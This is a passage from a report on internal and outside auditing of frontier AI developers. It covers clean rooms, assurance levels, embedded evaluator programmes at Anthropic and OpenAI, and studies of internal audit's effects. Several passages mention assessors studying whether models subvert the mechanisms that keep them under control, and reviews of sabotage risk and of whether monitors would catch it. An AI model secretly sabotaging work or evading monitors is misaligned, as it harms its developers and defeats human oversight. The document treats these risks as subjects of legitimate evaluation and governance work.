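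The technical evaluators work in a *clean room*, a sealed computing environment where they can examine material but not take it away. The company disconnects it from outside networks, disables copying, external drives and screen capture, and records what the auditors do. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, auditors may have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters.

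The auditors cannot take evidence away, so the company has to store their working papers securely inside the clean room. Otherwise nobody could later check how the auditors reached their conclusions.

The records of the auditors' activity show which files they opened, and therefore what they suspect. At most companies the security team would run the clean room, so it could use these records to follow an audit of its own work. The audit committee could avoid this by choosing someone outside the security team to review the records.

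A company can also limit how long auditors have access to a model and how many requests they may send it, which makes it harder for anyone to extract large amounts of information. OpenAI set both limits when it let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, inspect the private reasoning of two models.

A cap on requests also limits what auditors can find. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 requests and Tolland allows its auditors 500, they have only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure. If they saw none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 0.6%. Tolland could allow far more requests inside a clean room, since the auditors could not take the model's answers away.

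Monzo gives its auditors full access to records and staff, but may limit highly sensitive information to the chief auditor. This would be risky at an AI developer, where the chief auditor may not be able to interpret a training log and would have nobody to ask. Clearing one technical specialist as well would be safer. Executives might also label something "highly sensitive" because it is embarrassing, so the auditors need to be able to challenge the label. At Monzo, the chief auditor takes problems with access to the chair of the audit committee.

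### When auditors must lower their conclusion

If a company will not provide the necessary evidence even under these safeguards, the auditors have to weaken their conclusion. Reasonable assurance requires a minimum level of access. Below that level, Gomez and colleagues would allow only limited assurance, with an explanation of how the missing evidence affects the result.

Whether a gap matters depends on what the auditors want to conclude and whether other evidence could fill it. Suppose Tolland withholds its logs of who copied the weights. If the company that stores the weights keeps equally complete records, the auditors could use those and still give reasonable assurance. If they have only interviews and a few approval forms, they could give limited assurance by reporting that they found no sign of unapproved copying. If they have no useful evidence about copying, they should give no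 assurance about it. They could still give reasonable assurance that the approval system is well designed if they have its full documentation.

The auditors should agree on access before they begin and tell the audit committee if management later refuses it. In their report, they should state beside the conclusion which records the company withheld, who made that decision and what they cannot conclude as a result. Otherwise executives could benefit from refusing access, because "no sign of unapproved copying" sounds reassuring to a director who does not know that the auditors never saw the logs. If the report discloses this, the director can ask whether withholding the logs is justified and, if it isn't, press the board to order management to release them.

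## How outside assessors fit with internal audit

Combined assurance means coordinating everyone who reports to the board on risk, so that the company neither misses nor duplicates work. For example, a director who learns that Tolland's auditors never saw the logs of who copied the weights could find out whether the security team read them, or an outside firm that tested the company's defences. South Africa's 2009 code of corporate governance, known as King III, popularised the term. The IIA's "integrated assurance" is a similar concept.

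### Mapping who checks what

The usual tool is an assurance map, a table of the company's main risks and the people who examine each one. Tolland's might look like this:

| Risk | Risk team | Internal audit | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps criminals hack | Reviews every test | Audited the testing process | Ran its own tests |
| Someone steals the weights | Reviews access requests | Audited permissions | Tried to break in |
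| Tolland tells outsiders about incidents too late | No work | Audited detection and reporting | No work |
| A model misbehaves while staff use it | Reads alerts | No work | No work |

The last row has a gap because only management checks that risk. The first row may show duplicated work, since three groups are probably asking the evaluation team for the same transcripts.

A full row on the map can still be misleading. The outside assessor may have tested a model that Tolland has since replaced, so the map should record dates and model versions. The three groups may also rely on the same incomplete records. If they all work from the transcripts that Tolland's incident team searched, they will all miss those on the contractor's platform, and the board will receive three reports with the same gap.

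Standard 9.5 of the Global Internal Audit Standards requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other providers of assurance, inside and outside the company, and to consider relying on their work. If coordination fails, the executive must raise the matter with senior management and, if necessary, the board. An audit team that relies on someone else's work must document why, and it remains responsible for its own conclusions.

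Suppose Tolland's auditors want to use the outside assessor's hacking tests instead of commissioning their own. Under the guidance that accompanies the standard, they would consider the assessor's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, competence and care, and whether the evidence supports the findings. If Tolland's head of research chose which model the assessor tested, the auditors might accept the results for that model but not apply them to others. The auditors would still be responsible for any conclusions they drew from the assessor's work.

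### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a job close to an internal auditor's, in which embedded evaluators can assess how the company operates, verify that it keeps its safety commitments and identify its blind spots.

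METR was the first to get this access, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

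Anthropic therefore sets the limits, and METR largely chooses what to examine within them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes Anthropic as saying that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. METR reports to the public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

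Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker rights. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

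Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture will test that rule. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. An internal auditor who wanted to rely on Accenture's work would have to examine those interests under Standard 9.5.

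### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will look for this in training, in evaluations and in the company's internal use of its models, and ask whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

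The terms for talking to staff are stricter than an internal auditor could accept. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also limits what Apollo may publish. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot report this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

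METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also raise access disputes with that committee.

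Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and that it will help them monitor and debug training. That work is useful, but it supports the first line, so a board should not count it as independent assurance.

Several people have complained that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In December Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI answers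 that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The more important omission for internal audit, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### Auditors, assessors and bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The table compares three of the 2026 arrangements with internal audit and with resident bank examiners in the United States.

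| | Who sets the scope | Who can cut or delay the report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within Anthropic's limits on access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | The public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Both, by agreement | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | The public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Both, by agreement | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | The public, and a board committee in full |
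| Internal audit | Chief audit executive, with the board's approval | Management should have no such power | The board |
| Resident bank examiners | The supervisory agency | The agency | The agency and the bank, usually in confidence |

Bank examiners have legal powers that the assessors lack. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

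Another difference is the number of people. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

Gyges is right about authority, because a company that admits assessors voluntarily can stop doing so. But METR publishes its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. An examiner can force a bank to fix a problem the public never hears about, while METR can tell the public about a problem but then has to hope that embarrassment, customers or a regulator will make the company fix it. Internal audit can neither force a fix nor go public, so it depends on the board to act.

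### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows that an outside review can cover a developer's own risk assessment. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model working inside a company would secretly act against the company in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible. It had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team review the report and asked METR for an outside review.

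METR broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with all the reasoning. METR says its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal materials (some unredacted), written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It also drew on its earlier measurements, not made for this review, of how long a task Claude models could complete.

A review like this tests an argument. If Anthropic argues that monitors would catch a model sabotaging research, the reviewer can ask what the monitors cover and whether the evidence supports the claim. An internal auditor would also want to know whether the monitors had run every night since January, which answers and interviews alone could not show. All three kinds of non-public evidence came from Anthropic, so METR would have struggled to notice a document that nobody mentioned.

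METR has since gained more access, receiving the full unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its review (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of Anthropic's internal review among its evidence, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. In-house checking can therefore save an outside assessor work, provided the assessor looks critically at who did the checking.

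Outside reviewers can also disagree with the company in public. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Internal auditors could have raised the same doubt, but only with the board.

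On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much evidence redaction can keep from readers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

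That assessment was separate from the embedded programme and had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. It is not evidence that October's narrower terms have failed, but it does show why a board should insist on the full version, since the need to keep a training method from competitors is a poor reason to keep it from the company's own directors.

### Proposals for fuller outside audits

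Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

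- AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems within a limited time, in which the auditors still take a good deal of the company's information on trust.
- AAL-2 adds deeper access and looks more widely at how the company is run.
- AAL-3 requires longer and more searching work, with much less reliance on the company's word.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors.

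Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels are useful because "independent assessment" could otherwise mean anything from a week of testing to a permanent inspection. OpenAI's pilots, with their narrow subjects and approved interviewees, look closest to AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic seems to allow an assessment nearer AAL-2, but access alone isn't enough to meet a level, and six people may not have time to use all of it.

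The levels are a different scale from limited and reasonable assurance. An auditor who assumes the records are genuine could have reasonable assurance that staff reviewed their alerts on time. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out forged records.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent outsider assess whether a developer is complying with its own safety framework. This is a narrower job, and none of OpenAI's four assessors has it. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect costs, security risks and possible damage to the company's reputation, which they think practices from other industries could partly reduce.

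A company would have to decide who conducts the review, what information the reviewers use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. Homewood and colleagues offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches to each question, so a developer can begin modestly.

At Tolland, a modest outside review might compare the commitments in the company's framework with the records of one launch. A fuller review would follow several launches, interview staff and require management to respond before the next release. Much of this would repeat the work of an internal governance audit. The outside assessor would mainly add credibility with people who have no reason to trust Tolland's employees.

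### Whether outside assessment can replace internal audit

There is a good case for relying on outside assessors. They already have the scarce technical skills, and their careers do not depend on the chief executive they are examining. They can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An auditor employed by one of these developers would struggle to learn whether the other three monitored their models better.

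Outside assessors can also inform the public, whereas an internal audit report normally stays in the company. This matters most where a founder controls the board, because an embedded assessor could at least publish a finding that the directors ignored. On this view, a company that gives six METR employees access to its systems gains little by hiring six internal auditors to read the same files.

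The first opposing argument is that internal auditors have more time than outside assessors. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Internal auditors could have learned the systems before the incident and returned six months later to check the repairs.

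Internal auditors can also check whether the material a company gives its assessors is complete. If OpenAI selects a set of transcripts for Transluce, Transluce can judge those transcripts but will find it harder to learn what OpenAI left out. Omissions need not be dishonest. Anthropic discovered its missing set of transcripts only while gathering material for METR, which suggests that outside review can prompt a company to check its records and that someone should have checked them sooner.

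Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself, for instance on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. It concludes that outside assessors need an employee's access. The same point also supports internal audit, because procedures change every week and internal auditors can keep checking them after an outside assessor's four-month pilot ends.

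Outside assessors could do most of what internal auditors do, including checking that records are complete, if they had enough staff and a legal right to broad, permanent access that the company could not withdraw. Banks have long had examiners of this kind and still have internal auditors. Guidance from the US Federal Reserve in 2013 allows examiners to rely on a bank's internal audit work once they have judged the audit function effective.

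The board would also still need someone it could direct. Tolland's audit committee can ask its auditors to spend 80 days on incident reporting, but it has no right to set METR's priorities, and METR would be less independent if the committee could set them. Internal audit cannot replace outside assessors either, because the public finds it less credible.

If a developer had neither internal audit nor an embedded outside team like METR's, the outside team would probably be the quicker way to find serious problems with its models. The board would still need internal audit, particularly of security, incident reporting and compliance with the company's own framework. At Tolland, the auditors could reconcile the list of transcripts with the network logs before an assessor arrived. The assessor should then choose transcripts from the full list and repeat part of the reconciliation, since Tolland's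 auditors might have missed a platform too.

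## What studies find about the effects of internal audit

The case for internal audit at AI developers has so far been based on incentives, a few incidents and hypothetical examples. Companies in other industries have employed internal auditors for decades, so researchers can measure the effects there. They have mostly studied listed companies and accounting problems, such as fraud and misleading profit figures. Most studies find that companies with better internal audit do better, but very few can show that the auditors were the cause.

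Companies have questioned the benefits of internal audit. In 2013 the Nasdaq stock exchange proposed requiring every listed company to have an internal audit function, but later shelved the plan. Jiang, Messier and Wood report in *The Association between Internal Audit Operations-Related Services and Firm Operating Performance* that 13 of the 16 letters Nasdaq received opposed the idea, and that one of the main complaints was too little evidence of value to justify the cost.

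### Misconduct by senior managers

Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, used the IIA's benchmarking survey, which 617 companies answered at least once for the years 2000 to 2009. Ege scored each company's internal audit from 0 to 6, based on the auditors' experience, professional certificates and training, the size of their budget relative to others in the industry, and whether they reported to the audit committee. The sixth item was whether the company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers, which lowered the score.

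Ege counted misconduct in any year for which US authorities accused a company's managers of fraud, bribery or similar intentional wrongdoing, or for which the company settled a shareholder lawsuit. By this measure, 138 of 1,398 company-years (9.9%) had misconduct. The average audit score was 2.5 in those years and 3.4 in the others.

Large companies have more misconduct and differ in many other ways, so Ege adjusted for size, debt, industry, year and the quality of the board, audit committee and external auditor. After these adjustments, a company one standard deviation (about 1.3 points) above the average score was 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct, roughly a quarter of the 9.9% base rate. Ege reports a much smaller reduction, 0.5 percentage points, for a company that is average in every respect. Such a company had only a 1.6% chance of misconduct to begin with, so the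 relative reduction is similar.

Ege then split the score into competence and objectivity. Greater competence was associated with less misconduct, but greater objectivity was not. Of the six characteristics, only certification had a statistically significant effect of its own.

The evidence for these narrower findings is weak. Ege used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach statistical significance. On the more common two-sided test, the result for the overall score is still significant (*p* ≈ 0.02), but the result for competence just misses the usual 5% threshold and the result for certification is not significant even at 10%.

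Ege warns against reading the finding on objectivity as evidence that objectivity has no effect. From 2004 onwards, more than 90% of the internal audit teams reported to the audit committee, so there was little variation to study.

Ege also looked at what companies did after a scandal, comparing them with similar-sized companies in the same industry that had no misconduct. During the misconduct, the audit score was about half a point lower at the offending companies. Afterwards it rose by 0.7 points relative to the comparison group, mainly because the offending companies had more experienced and better certified auditors. Ege takes this as a sign that boards believe good auditors deter misconduct.

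Boards may well believe it, but that is weak evidence that it is true. A company may also hire better auditors because a regulator insists or because it wants to look reformed. For example, the drug company Amgen promised the US government an internal audit programme for healthcare compliance after illegally marketing two drugs.

The study also missed any misconduct that never came to light. A company would appear free of misconduct if its auditors discovered a bribe early and the company quietly stopped it, or if the auditors helped to hide it. Ege cites cases in which the US securities regulator implicated internal audit in managers' misconduct. Cases also take years to surface, which may be why Ege found misconduct in 17 of 75 company-years in 2000 but only 2 of 143 in 2009.

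Of Ege's additional results, the one on misconduct outside accounting, such as bribing foreign officials, is the most interesting for AI developers. External auditors pay little attention to this misconduct, so the board may depend on internal audit to find it. A higher overall score was also associated with less of it, although neither competence nor objectivity had a clear effect separately.

### Whether independence and competence work alone

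Misconduct cases are rare, so many researchers study a milder problem called earnings management, in which managers use accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are. The restaurant chain, for instance, might put off recording a large repair bill until January so that December looks profitable.

Researchers cannot see why a manager delayed a bill, so they estimate how far a company's reported profit should differ from its cash flow, given its sales and equipment. They treat the unexplained remainder, known as abnormal accruals, as a sign of manipulation. The measure is rough because an honest company with an unusual year will also have a large remainder.

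*Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) used data from 2000 to 2005 to compare measures of earnings management with the quality of internal audit. Later researchers disagree about what the study found. Jiang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the study, cite it as evidence that better internal audit goes with less earnings management. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) calls the evidence mixed and offers an explanation.

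Prawitt and colleagues added together several characteristics of internal audit teams, some to do with competence and others with independence, and gave each the same weight. This assumes that a team can make up for a lack of one with more of the other, which Abbott and colleagues doubted. An incompetent auditor will not find a delayed repair bill, however independent they are, and a skilled auditor who is afraid of the finance chief may find it and keep quiet.

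A made-up example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose one team scores 0.9 for competence and 0.1 for independence, while another scores 0.5 for both. If the scores are added, both teams get 1.0. If they are multiplied, the first gets 0.09 and the second 0.25. In a statistical model, researchers can allow for this by including the product of competence (*C*) and independence (*I*):

abnormal accruals = *a* + *bC* + *cI* + *d*(*C* × *I*)

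The effect of each additional unit of competence is then *b* + *dI*, so it depends on how independent the team is. If *d* is zero, the effect of each quality does not depend on the other.

Abbott and colleagues tested the idea using survey answers from 189 heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies, covering the 2009 financial year. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit team, and independence by the audit committee's influence over the auditors compared with management's. They did not use the formal reporting line to measure independence because 96% of heads of internal audit in an earlier survey had said they reported to the audit committee, so the line may be a formality.

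One study found that internal audit monitored financial reporting effectively only when it was both competent and independent. Whether either quality improved a company's accounts depended on the other.

Ege looked for the same kind of interaction and did not find one, but the two results may not conflict. Ege's measure of independence relied heavily on the formal reporting line, and Ege suggests that every company in the sample may have been objective enough for competence to make a difference. If so, Ege was comparing more and less skilled auditors who all had some minimum of independence, while Abbott and colleagues used a measure that let them distinguish real from nominal independence.

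The study by Abbott and colleagues is therefore better evidence on this point, but it uses hourly cost to measure skill, which is crude because rich companies pay more for everything. It also covers only large American companies in a single year, and relies on heads of audit to describe how much power management has over them.

Results from other countries vary. Ismael and Kamel found that in the UK, auditors' competence did more than their independence to reduce earnings management that inflates profits. In Malaysia, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* initially found that companies with better internal audit had larger, not smaller, abnormal accruals. Companies with messy accounts may have hired better auditors to sort them out.

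The rule that auditors should report to the board also went largely untested for a long time. As late as 2010, Norman, Rose and Rose observed that nobody had systematically investigated its supposed benefits (*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*). The argument for the rule is still strong, but it rests more on reasoning and on interviews about capture than on measured results.

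### Profits and the advice auditors give

Internal auditors also examine how well a company runs. They might look for waste in the purchasing department or advise on the risks of entering a new market. Jiang and colleagues describe an audit of one company's research and development department, which had outsourced some of its work. The auditors found no formal process for managing projects, so the company could misjudge what the outsourcing cost and whether it was worth it.

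To find out whether such work pays, Jiang and colleagues matched 268 responses to a 2010 worldwide survey of internal auditors with their companies' accounts. They scored each audit team on how much operational work it did, the skills it looked for, whether it advised on strategy, how much consulting it did, and whether the respondent strongly agreed that it added value. Companies that scored above the median had a return on operating assets 4.5 percentage points higher than the rest.

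An effect of that size is hard to believe, because the median company's entire return was 4.6% and an audit department is a small part of any company. The score also included the auditors' opinion of their own value, which may be higher at companies that are doing well. But the result held when Jiang and colleagues left out each item in turn.

The researchers also found that companies that had done well the year before were no more likely to use their auditors in this way, which counts against the idea that profits came first. To deal with other hidden differences between companies, they used the usual practice in each company's home country. This method assumes that auditors tend to follow their country's custom, and that the custom affects a company's profits only through its own auditors. The second assumption is doubtful for 2009, when the recession hit some countries much harder than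 others.

Another check compared 43 pairs of companies that were alike in other respects. The companies whose auditors did more operational work had an average return of 5.1%, against −1.6% for the others. With so few pairs, a gap like this could fairly easily be due to chance, although the effect was statistically significant after adjusting for remaining differences.

The benefit appeared only at companies that compete by cutting costs in an established market. Jiang and colleagues found none at companies that grow by inventing products and entering new markets. They had expected this because auditors usually lack the skills for that work. Frontier AI developers belong to the second group, so they should not set up internal audit in the hope of higher profits.

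The benefit was also smaller at companies that outsourced more than a quarter of their internal audit, but Ege found no link between outsourcing and misconduct. Both results could be right, because advising on how to run a purchasing department probably requires more knowledge of the company than checking for bribes does.

### Audited and unaudited units

Whole companies are hard to compare because they differ in many ways. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are internal audits associated with reductions in perceived risk?*, instead compared audited units with unaudited ones. The heads of the audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance.

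This is a better comparison, since units of one company share a board, a chief executive and a culture. But it doesn't account for why the auditors chose those units. Audit plans start with the riskiest areas, and a unit that has an unusually bad year will often improve the next year without any help.

The ratings are also opinions from people who had just been audited. A manager may feel safer because the auditors left satisfied. A good audit could even look bad on this measure. If auditors show the head of an evaluation team that its tests miss half of all divided attacks, that person should now rate the risk higher than before, even though the company is better off for knowing.

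Carcello and colleagues found larger reductions in perceived risk where internal audit served as a training ground for managers. Ege treats that practice as a weakness, as do Abbott and colleagues, because an auditor who hopes for a job in management has a reason not to annoy future bosses. *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting* supports their concern. This experiment repeated and extended an earlier one by Barr-Pulliam on auditors who test controls continuously. Frequent testing lowered the perceived likelihood of earnings management by an amount that depended on whether the company used internal audit as a training ground.

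The disagreement may come from what each study measured. Ambitious auditors who know the business may give advice that unit heads find useful, and the ambition that makes them slow to report a senior manager may also make them pleasant to deal with. If an AI developer staffed its audits with safety researchers on loan, the board could not tell from their old team's high ratings whether they had gone easy on that team.

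### Why it is hard to prove that auditors make the difference

A careful board tends to hire good auditors, but it also tends to choose honest executives, pay for decent accounting systems and ask awkward questions. If such a company has little misconduct, that may be because of the auditors or because of the other things the board does. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as the share of independent directors, but nobody has a good measure of how seriously a board takes its job.

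One remedy is to find what statisticians call an instrument, which here means something that changes the quality of internal audit and affects misconduct only through that change. If a rule forced some companies but not similar ones to improve their auditors, researchers could compare the two groups without worrying that the companies with better auditors also had more careful boards.

Ege tried two instrumental variables. The first was the average quality of internal audit at other companies in the same industry. It predicted the quality of a company's own auditors, but the part of quality that it predicted had no significant link to misconduct. The second was a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, which requires internal audit. Listing was unrelated to audit quality among the companies studied, all of which had volunteered for a benchmarking survey. Ege reports both failures and asks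 readers to bear them in mind. The main result therefore remains a correlation, though the failures don't show that internal audit has no effect, since both instruments were weak or doubtful.

Auditors also find more problems when they look harder, which can make good auditors look bad. Ege compared the companies in the survey with companies of similar size in the same industries that had not taken part:

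| | Took part in the survey | Did not take part |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses in financial controls | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Accounting fraud alleged by authorities | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Companies that benchmarked their auditors had more known problems. The figures don't show whether these companies had more problems than others or were just better at finding them.

Two often-cited lines of research are hard to interpret because internal audit can affect both how many problems occur and how many are found. Jiang and colleagues cite Lin and others (2011), who link good internal audit to stronger controls over financial reporting. Companies have to disclose serious faults in these controls, known as material weaknesses, but they can disclose only the faults that somebody has found. A company that discloses none may therefore have excellent controls or poor auditors. Schuett cites Coram, Ferguson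 and Moroney (2008) as evidence that internal audit improves fraud prevention. But preventing fraud reduces the number of cases while detecting it increases the number known, so a simple count of known cases can't separate the two effects.

An experiment best addresses the problem of careful boards, because the researcher decides who gets which kind of auditor. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Burton and colleagues, in which managers relied more on recommendations from in-house auditors than from outsourced ones in some situations. Such an experiment can establish a cause, but only for what people say they would do in an invented case. None of these studies has randomly assigned good and bad auditors to real companies, and it is hard to imagine a board agreeing to take part.

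Internal audit probably reduces misconduct somewhat. The link holds after many adjustments in Ege's data, there is an obvious way for audit to have this effect, and the study by Abbott and colleagues finds an effect where theory predicts one. But the true reduction could easily be much smaller than a quarter.

### When audits fix the paperwork

Safety audits in industries such as construction and chemicals are much more relevant to the risks of frontier AI than accounting is, because they deal with physical hazards and rare, severe accidents. The safety researchers Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae have drawn attention to audits that correct paperwork but leave the hazards in place.

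For example, suppose a chemical plant has a pressure valve that sticks, and staff are supposed to inspect it every month. An auditor notices that nobody signed the inspection form in March and recommends that supervisors check the forms. The supervisors do so, and by June every form is signed. The auditor then closes the finding even though the valve still sticks.

Nobody in this example has been dishonest. A missing signature takes a minute to find and nobody can dispute it, while testing the valve requires an engineer and perhaps a day's lost production. The plant manager also prefers the finding about the form because it costs almost nothing to fix. If the board judges its auditors by how many findings management has closed, everyone has a reason to produce more findings like it.

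Auditors at an AI developer could also end up checking forms instead of the safeguards themselves, as in the valve example. They might find that a safety case has no named owner, that a risk register is out of date or that a reviewer did not record the reasons for closing an alert. These faults can matter, as unclear ownership did in the coding model example, but adding an owner's name to the register would not have improved that model's filter.

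Auditors could guard against this by asking what each recommendation would physically or technically change. If it would only make a document more complete, they should also find and test the hazard the document was meant to control. The audit committee could ask for findings about documents to be listed separately from findings about physical or technical changes, so that closing 60 findings in a year would look less impressive if 55 of them were about documents.

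Schuett expects some AI risk assessment methods to be poor. If a method is poor, even a thorough check that staff followed it can miss the hazard. Design effectiveness is therefore a bigger concern in AI than in accounting, where rules such as those for recording a repair bill are old and mostly sound.

None of the statistical studies distinguishes between these kinds of audit. A team of certified auditors who report to the audit committee would score well on Ege's measure whether they spent the year testing valves or checking signatures.

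### What could apply to AI developers

The finding that auditors need both skill and independence is the most likely to apply to AI developers, because the reasoning behind it does not depend on accounting. Abbott and colleagues' measure of independence is also worth copying. Nearly every company has a reporting line for its auditors on a chart, so a developer's board should ask who actually decides their budget, scope and pay.

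Internal auditors at an AI developer would need different skills. The certificates in Ege's study were for accountants, fraud examiners and internal auditors, and there is no reason to think they would help anyone judge a test for biological weapons risks, so the study is not a reason to hire certified accountants for that work.

The evidence most relevant to AI developers is about security. Schuett cites a 2012 study by Steinbart and others, which found that internal IT audits can improve information security. Stafford and others have studied how such audits identify staff who break security policies. Stoel and colleagues found that the quality of an IT audit depends on, among other things, the auditors' technical competence and their relationship with the people they audit. A developer protecting its model weights has much the same problems with passwords, permissions and careless contractors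 as a bank does, though it may face more capable attackers.

Ege's results on misconduct could apply to deliberate wrongdoing at an AI developer, such as an executive hiding a failed safety test from a regulator. Fear of discovery should deter that executive about as well as it deters one who hides a debt. But many of the AI failures that worry people are honest mistakes. A research team may sincerely believe that a model is safe, or may never have thought of the way in which it turns out to be dangerous. Deterrence doesn't prevent such mistakes, so auditors would have to find them, and the misconduct studies don't measure how well auditors do this.

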